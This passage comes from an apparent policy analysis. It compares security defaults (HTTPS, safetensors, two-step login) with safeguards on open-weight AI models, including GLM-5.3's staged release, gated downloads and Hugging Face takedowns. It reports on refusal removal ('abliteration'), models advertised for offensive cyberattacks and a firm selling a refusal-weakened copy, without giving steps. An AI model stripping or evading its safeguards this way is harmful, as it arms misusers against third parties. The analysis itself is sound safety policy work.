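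In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) checked the million most popular websites in August 2017 and set aside the top 10,000 to study smaller sites. Of the rest, including many blogs, small businesses and forums, 45% had working encryption. The share varied a lot between hosting companies.

| Host | How a customer got encryption | Smaller sites with valid encryption |
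|---|---|---:|
| Cloudflare | Free and already on for new sites | 80.6% |
| Digital Ocean | Customer set it up on a rented server | 50.7% |
| OVH | Free and already on for new sites | 49.2% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 42.8% |
| Owner's own servers | Owner arranged everything | 25.4% |
| GoDaddy | Extra fee or a more expensive plan | 23.8% |

The 19-point gap between GoDaddy and Hetzner suggests that price matters. The effect of the default is less clear. Cloudflare and OVH both switched encryption on for new sites, yet they were 31 points apart, and OVH was only 6 points ahead of Hetzner, where customers had to ask for it. The hosts' customers probably differed too. Digital Ocean, for example, attracts people who can run their own server, which may be why it had such high uptake without offering any help.

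A free tool seems to have done little by itself to spread website encryption. Certbot, a free program, can set up encryption on the two most common kinds of web server, but Mirian and colleagues found that whether a site's server worked with such a tool barely helped predict whether the site was encrypted.

Hosting companies had a much bigger effect. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that three of them accounted for 47% of the domains that Let's Encrypt covered after its first year. Most of their customers presumably never made a decision about encryption. Elsewhere, some people obtained a certificate and didn't use it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains with a free certificate were using it. Aertsen and colleagues found 63% in their sample, and some of the remaining sites had closed or were using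 another supplier's certificate.

Automation also helped sites stay encrypted. Before Let's Encrypt, owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them. Aas and colleagues found that only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came late, although its certificates last just 90 days. The short life was partly meant to encourage automation, since few people want to renew a certificate by hand four times a year.

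Meanwhile, Google pressed site owners to encrypt. It ranked encrypted sites higher in its search results, and in January 2017 Chrome began to label some unencrypted pages "Not secure". Chrome 68 extended the label to all of them in 2018. Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust* shows the encrypted share rising from 39.5% when Let's Encrypt launched to 45.0% six months later, so growth was under way before the labels appeared, but the labels seem to have sped it up. Josh Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt and could easily have credited its free certificates, told Threatpost that hosts of all sizes were moving faster as a direct result of Chrome 68.

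None of these studies measured whether criminals or governments intercepted less traffic. Encryption doesn't protect visitors from a dishonest site. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, were using encryption by 2019.

### A safer file format for model weights

For years, developers mostly saved model weights with pickle, a general-purpose tool in the Python programming language. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so an attacker can disguise malicious software as a model and target the people who download it. In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers and a description of them.

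Both formats have always been free, so price can't explain a switch from one to the other. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that safetensors files also load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, an advantage unrelated to safety.

At first, developers had to choose the new safetensors format. Hugging Face made this easy with a tool that converts a model and offers the new file to the model's owner, who only has to accept it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 43,000 of these offers. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% unanswered or undecided, though the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

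Many owners may not have noticed the offer to convert their model. Anyone can ask the tool to convert anyone else's model, so some offers presumably went to people who no longer maintained theirs. A few owners had better reasons to hesitate, such as a converted file that failed to load. One developer recommended the format more for its speed than as a "precaution".

The conversion tool still mattered a great deal to those who switched. Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 older repositories that were still active in 2024. About 400 had accepted a conversion, and such conversions made up 95.7% of updates that added safetensors files. But 98.7% of the converted repositories also kept the old file.

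Hugging Face then changed the default in transformers, its library for building and running models. From 31 October 2023, the library saved models as safetensors unless the user chose otherwise (Debut, 2023, *Safetensors serialization by default*).

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures exaggerate the fall, because the first includes old models and the second doesn't. But a new default mainly affects newly saved models, so we would expect a low figure for recent ones if the default worked. Comparing the second figure with a count of repositories created just before October 2023 would be a better test.

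Rising downloads from repositories containing pickle files don't necessarily mean that pickle use is growing. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an increase in these downloads from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over two years. Kellas and colleagues' figures show that about 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and transformers loads the safer file by default when it finds both.

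Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. Attackers can keep using pickle files even if everyone else stops.

PyTorch, the main software framework for building models, tried to make pickle safer with a restricted loader, which opens a pickle file but allows only a short list of operations. The loader became available as an option in November 2022, and PyTorch later turned it on by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would reject. People downloaded from those repositories 79.6 million times a month.

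Users can add exceptions, but they must work out for themselves which are safe. Some maintainers of other libraries switched the loader off for everyone who loads models through their library. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this because its models need operations that the loader blocks. Kellas and colleagues manually checked one of those models, which had more than a million downloads, and found it harmless.

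### Two-step login

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google encouraged people to turn it on for several years before deciding to enrol 150 million accounts automatically (Fortune, 2021). By February 2022, it had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and made two-step login compulsory for over 2 million YouTube creators, according to *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022). Two-step login was free both before and after the change. However, Kim doesn't say how many people later turned it off, so fewer accounts may have stayed protected than Google enrolled.

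Kim reports that Google found a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among users enrolled in two-step verification. SC Magazine explains that the comparison was with accounts that weren't enrolled, not with the same accounts before enrolment. Google chose whom to enrol, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully people had set up their accounts. Still, the second step probably explains much of a difference that large.

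In March 2023, GitHub began requiring two-step login for people who contribute code to its site. Nearly 95% of the contributors it told to enrol that year did so, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), and the number of active contributors with two-step login rose by 54%. GitHub had also worked hard to make enrolment easier, and requests for help with two-step login fell by a third even as more people used it. GitHub doesn't report whether attackers took over fewer accounts.

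### Protecting other people and getting in the user's way

An AI safeguard is usually harder for users to like than any of these protections, because it often protects other people and sometimes blocks what they want to do. Some of these protections have one of those drawbacks, but none fully has both.

Website encryption mainly protects visitors, but the site's owner has to set it up. The small firm selling a homework helper faced a similar problem, because its filter would have benefited pupils more than the firm. Chrome's label gave site owners their own reason to add encryption, since a warning can drive customers away. AI services would be harder to label this way. A browser can check for encryption almost instantly, but checking a chatbot's filter takes a batch of test requests, and the operator could remove the filter the next day.

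GitHub's requirement also protects third parties. Someone who takes over a developer's account can slip malicious code into software that many other people use, and GitHub gives this as the reason for the rule in *Software security starts with the developer*. But two-step login never blocks the code a developer wants to publish. Requiring an AI filter would be more of a burden, so 95% compliance looks like a best case.

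PyTorch's loader is the closest example here of a safeguard that refuses its own user. Some maintainers turned it off even though it protects the people who use it and would accept about 85% of the repositories in the sample. Presumably even more people would turn off an AI filter that blocked as large a share of harmless requests and mainly protected others.

Chrome's developers have been cautious about interrupting people with security warnings. Since 2022, users have been able to choose a setting that warns them before they open an unencrypted site. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced plans to turn on a milder version for everyone a year later. In an earlier trial with a small share of users, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users can click past the warning or turn the setting off. By comparison, at Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate in Meta's tests, someone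 who asked 100 harmless questions a week could lose as many as 11 answers.

These cases are a poor guide to what misusers would do. PyTorch's loader can stop an attack because it runs on the potential victim's computer, but a safeguard on a downloaded model runs on the computer of the person it is supposed to stop. People accept two-step login because they don't want to be hacked, or because they have to. We can infer very little from that about whether a fraudster would leave a filter on. A default might still stop some casual misusers who can't be bothered to change it, but none of these cases measures how many.

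Most good-faith developers would probably still go without an optional filter even if it were free and easy to install, given how many model owners never responded to a ready-made safetensors file. A filter could reach far more people if the hosting companies and programs they already use turned it on by default. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts of smaller sites had encrypted all their customers' sites, 69% of smaller sites would have had encryption. A filter would also need a simple way to allow particular kinds of request. Otherwise, developers who run into a few wrongful refusals may turn it off entirely, as flair's maintainers did with the loader.

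A requirement works only if someone can enforce it. GitHub can lock out users who don't comply. A company that runs open-weight models for other businesses has similar power over its customers, but nobody has that power over people who run a copy on their own computers.

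## What release delays, gated downloads and hosting rules achieve

Developers and hosting sites can influence how easily people get a model, but they can't control what people do with their own copies. A developer can delay releasing the weights or make people apply for them, and a site such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Removing a model's refusals doesn't defeat these measures, but they don't affect anyone who already has a copy. The table shows the expected effect of each measure.

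| Measure | Casual misusers | Determined misusers | Good-faith users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | Wait | Wait, or use another model | Mostly wait, while chosen partners get time to fix flaws |
| Gated download | May give up if someone checks applications | Lie, or get a copy from someone else | Fill in a form and risk rejection |
| Removal by a host | May give up, or take the next similar model | Find another copy or make one | Lose a tool unless they look elsewhere |

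There is little evidence to test these expectations. The best-documented delay is the one before the release of GLM-5.3.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, before wider access later. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Transformer reports that the American lab OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing in July 2025.

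Z.ai wrote in its model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last phase of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but had not set out to more than double its score for exploiting them.

According to Tse and colleagues, the security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and offered a hosted version, and finally published the weights. The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is included in the download. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

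The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze.it's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. The delay had lasted 11 days. The licence closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost freely, but Z.ai added one condition. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the plain MIT licence.

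Z.ai did not gate the download either. Hugging Face lists 442,064 downloads of the model. On 8 September, *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reported that the company Abliteration AI was selling access to a copy of GLM-5.3 whose refusals it had weakened. Z.ai could still check the identity of people who used its hosted version, but anyone refused there had an alternative within two weeks of the release.

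### What defenders could do in 11 days

A head start lets defenders use a model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can use the same model. Z.ai has published some figures on finding flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981.

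Repairs take longer. When Z.ai announced the model, it had disclosed 53 of the flaws, about 2%, and was keeping the details of the other 2,383 private. Finders withhold details to give a program's maintainers time to prepare a fix. Some of the undisclosed flaws may already have been fixed, so the share fixed was probably higher than 2%, but maintainers are unlikely to have dealt with most of the rest in 11 days. Some projects can work very fast. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws, probably found with AI, in three days in July. But few open-source projects have as many people as Linux, and a fix protects only those who install it.

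The 11-day delay was also short compared with the head start defenders already had. Anthropic had given trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. AISI estimated that open models usually trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, and 11 days would add only 5% to 9% to that lag. If a rival had published an equally capable model during those days, the delay would have achieved even less.

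Even a short delay can be useful. Partners can fix the few worst flaws they find in their own systems, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers who weren't partners. The developer can also test the model further and decide not to publish it, a choice it no longer has after release. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, don't report what the partners found or whether it changed anything. OpenAI did publish the worst-case tests behind its decision on gpt-oss. The extra time does not seem to have made GLM-5.3's refusals strong, since Irregular and Anthropic both found them weak after the release.

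The delay inconvenienced good-faith users very little, because they could use GLM-5.2 for another 11 days. It presumably hindered misusers about as little. No serious attacks were publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the following weeks, but this can't be credited to the delay, because the same might have been true if Z.ai had published on 14 August.

### Gated downloads

On Hugging Face, a model's owner can require visitors to log in and accept conditions before they download the files. Some owners also approve each request themselves. Meta, for example, requires personal details from anyone who wants Llama Guard 4, but a misuser can make these up in a minute. The requirement might deter people who worry about leaving a trail, but few others.

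The person who controls a gated download may also want the model to spread. Stokel-Walker describes a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Its uploader, Audnai, makes visitors accept conditions before they can access the files, and advertises that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Such conditions may protect the uploader from blame, but there is no reason to think they keep out people who would misuse the model.

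A stricter gate would resemble vetted access to a hosted model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in Transformer that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access to patient records. This would probably stop casual misusers, but an approved user could still pass the file on. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Because one leak can make the weights public, this kind of gate probably works best for small groups.

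Strict gates would also exclude some good-faith users, probably much the same people who struggle to get vetted access to hosted models. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people abandon a gated download, or who they are. Hugging Face could count the visitors who reach a gate and don't continue, but it would have to ask them why.

### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or access them without permission, as well as attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to the copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists ways the company can respond to a risky model: making it less visible on the site, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, and disabling access.

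The rule is easy to apply to a virus but much harder with a stripped model. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for computer break-ins. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program removes refusals, calls the result "an answering machine". A model without refusals will write a sex scene as readily as malicious code.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 by Audnai whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliteration" is a common way of removing refusals). Audnai's gated version and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 were still available when Stokel-Walker's article appeared on 11 November. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the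 others.

The company may have acted on a complaint about one model and never examined the rest. It may also have objected to the name. If so, uploaders will mainly learn to choose duller names, which would make the models slightly harder for casual misusers to find but wouldn't change what the models can do. However, the last model had an equally blunt description, so a rule about names would not explain why the company treated the models differently.

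GitHub has a more explicit procedure for code that both attackers and defenders use. When people are using the site to deliver an attack, GitHub usually puts the content behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. Where possible, it contacts the owner and makes restrictions temporary, and it hears appeals. The procedure suits code that is dangerous during a particular attack. A temporary restriction would achieve less against a model stripped of its safeguards, which is just as useful to attackers a month later.

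Enforcement can also be weak where the rule is clear. Hugging Face forbids sexual images of real people made without their consent. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* audited image-editing apps on the site and found signs that only 3% of them checked their output. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Because these apps run on its site, Hugging Face could require them to use filters, which it can't do for a model on someone's laptop.

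The number of models on Hugging Face makes its rules harder to enforce, but doesn't fully excuse gaps in enforcement. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site for hidden malicious software. The scan found five malicious repositories, two of them offering "uncensored" models, and Hugging Face disabled all five after people had downloaded them 2,428 times. A program can recognise a virus in a file more easily than an uploader's intentions. Still, Hugging Face could use a few keywords to search for models advertised for attacks, which is roughly how researchers have counted models with their safeguards removed.

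### Whether taking models down makes a difference

Alan Woodward, the security expert who called stripped models a magnet for criminals, accepts that a determined criminal can remove a model's safeguards without help. He thinks mass distribution is a separate problem because it gives stripped models to people who could not or would not remove the safeguards themselves, and he wants Hugging Face to discuss this. His argument is about casual misusers, the people an ordinary refusal is most likely to stop.

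Twenty accounts supplied more than 85% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's sample, so a host could review a few accounts and take down the most popular models with their safeguards removed.

The usual reply is that copies move elsewhere, and there are good examples. After pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. One of the five infected models in Faisal's account was still available through Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Lin and colleagues found that many stripped language models were already on several sites.

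If Hugging Face removed the 20 accounts with the most downloads, people might download from the next 20. Most of the leading accounts convert and repackage other people's models, which many others could do, and a thousand smaller accounts already offer something similar. The share of downloads shows which copies people find most convenient, but it is weak evidence of what they would do without them.

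On the other hand, Civitai acted alone, and the models it banned moved to another large, well-known site that was easy to search. If the main hosts all applied the same rule, the copies would probably end up on smaller sites or file-sharing networks. Determined misusers would follow them there, but some casual misusers wouldn't, especially if they worried about viruses. Nobody has measured how many people kept using the models after the Civitai ban, which would be better evidence of its effect than the number of models that moved.

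Removal can be worthwhile even if it works only partly. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, publishing a stripped copy reduced the share of casual misusers held back by the safeguard from 90% to 30%. If takedowns raised that share to 60%, they would prevent another 30,000 units of harm. Good-faith users would lose at most 25,000 units, and less if some of them found another copy. If takedowns raised the share only to 50%, they would prevent 20,000 units and might do more harm than good. So a host needs to know how many legitimate users depend on stripped models as well as how many misusers would give up.

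Download rules matter less for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so a casual misuser would need someone else to run it. Abliteration AI sells that service and doesn't offer its altered weights for download, so a download rule wouldn't affect its customers. Z.ai's licence probably doesn't restrict Abliteration AI either, given the $10 billion threshold. But a government could require companies that run models for others to check and monitor their customers, which would be easier to enforce than a rule for people with their own copies.

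### Proposals for releasing open weights

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai both discuss measures that work before the weights are public. Tse and colleagues cite the international report for two such measures: giving auditors full access before a release and releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Both can reveal problems while the developer can still respond.

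The framework, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned it. For a yellow-zone model, they should use a restricted or staged release, such as gated access, or offer only a hosted version while they evaluate the weights. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. The framework also recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones with the same abilities, because the developer can't add protection later.

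To place a model in a zone, developers judge what a skilled attacker could do with it, who could get it, where people would use it and how well society could cope. The framework relies on overall judgment and has no formula, so two honest developers could place the same model in different zones. Under the framework, hosting sites would take over some of the checks on users that a developer can no longer make. It leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harm.

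The framework's treatment of yellow-zone models has a gap. Their risks are tolerable only with extra measures, but many of those measures end when the developer publishes the weights. GLM-5.3, which the framework presents as an example of good practice, went from selected partners to anyone in 11 days. Staging only postpones the risk unless something improves between the stages, for instance if defenders fix flaws or tests show that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared.

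### Who would withhold weights, and who would not

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, want shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable, and object that developers currently decide alone. They cite how easily people remove safeguards, and the international report's warning that future open-weight models could help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also favours fixed limits. According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of models stripped of safeguards outweigh the risks, and stresses that nobody can regain control of a model after its release.

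Some companies that sell closed models have raised similar concerns. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticised Z.ai for releasing the model without meaningful safeguards. Both companies compete with Z.ai, but their concern is consistent with how they restrict their own most capable hacking models.

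The case for withholding weights rests mainly on capability tests and on the fact that a release can't be undone. No record of major attacks supports it. Supporters can reasonably answer that by the time such a record exists, the weights will have been public for months.

Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models. He argues that they are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in defence, as when GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate its intruder. Z.ai argues more broadly that small security teams and open-source developers shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers. Its ledger of flaws is evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. Nathan Lambert also cites the lack of attributed attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit in government tests,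 and suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, but GLM-5.3's later results have made that a weak argument.

Supporters also value openness because it spreads power. Tse and colleagues say it lowers barriers for new companies, improves access for poorer countries and gives more people a say in how AI develops. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and they don't depend on every model being open. A country can build a lot on a year-old model. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Uren cites a Z.ai manager who said in 2025 that Chinese companies do so partly to win acceptance abroad.

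Uren is wary of unlimited release. He expects people to strip the safeguards from each new model and use it to cause chaos, and he suspects the Chinese government won't tolerate this for long. In July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on open-weight models, while American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. The officials said they objected to the companies copying US models, so sanctions might restrict open weights without being designed to reduce misuse.

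Concordia AI and Z.ai favour staged release, and Bengio and colleagues support it in their report as one useful practice. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, says he would like researchers to study a different compromise, in which users could customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. This might satisfy a security tester who needs attack code but has no use for instructions on making a poison. It would not stop someone from removing the remaining safeguards, but fewer good-faith users would have a reason to publish or download a copy with no safeguards.

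Supporters of staged release and supporters of capability thresholds disagree less than they seem to. A staged release includes a threshold if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage, and it is only a delay if the developer will publish on a fixed date whatever it learns. Z.ai set a date, but it could have promised to publish once maintainers had fixed, say, 90% of the most serious flaws in its ledger. That would have tied the release to defenders' readiness, although a rival with no such rule could still have published first.
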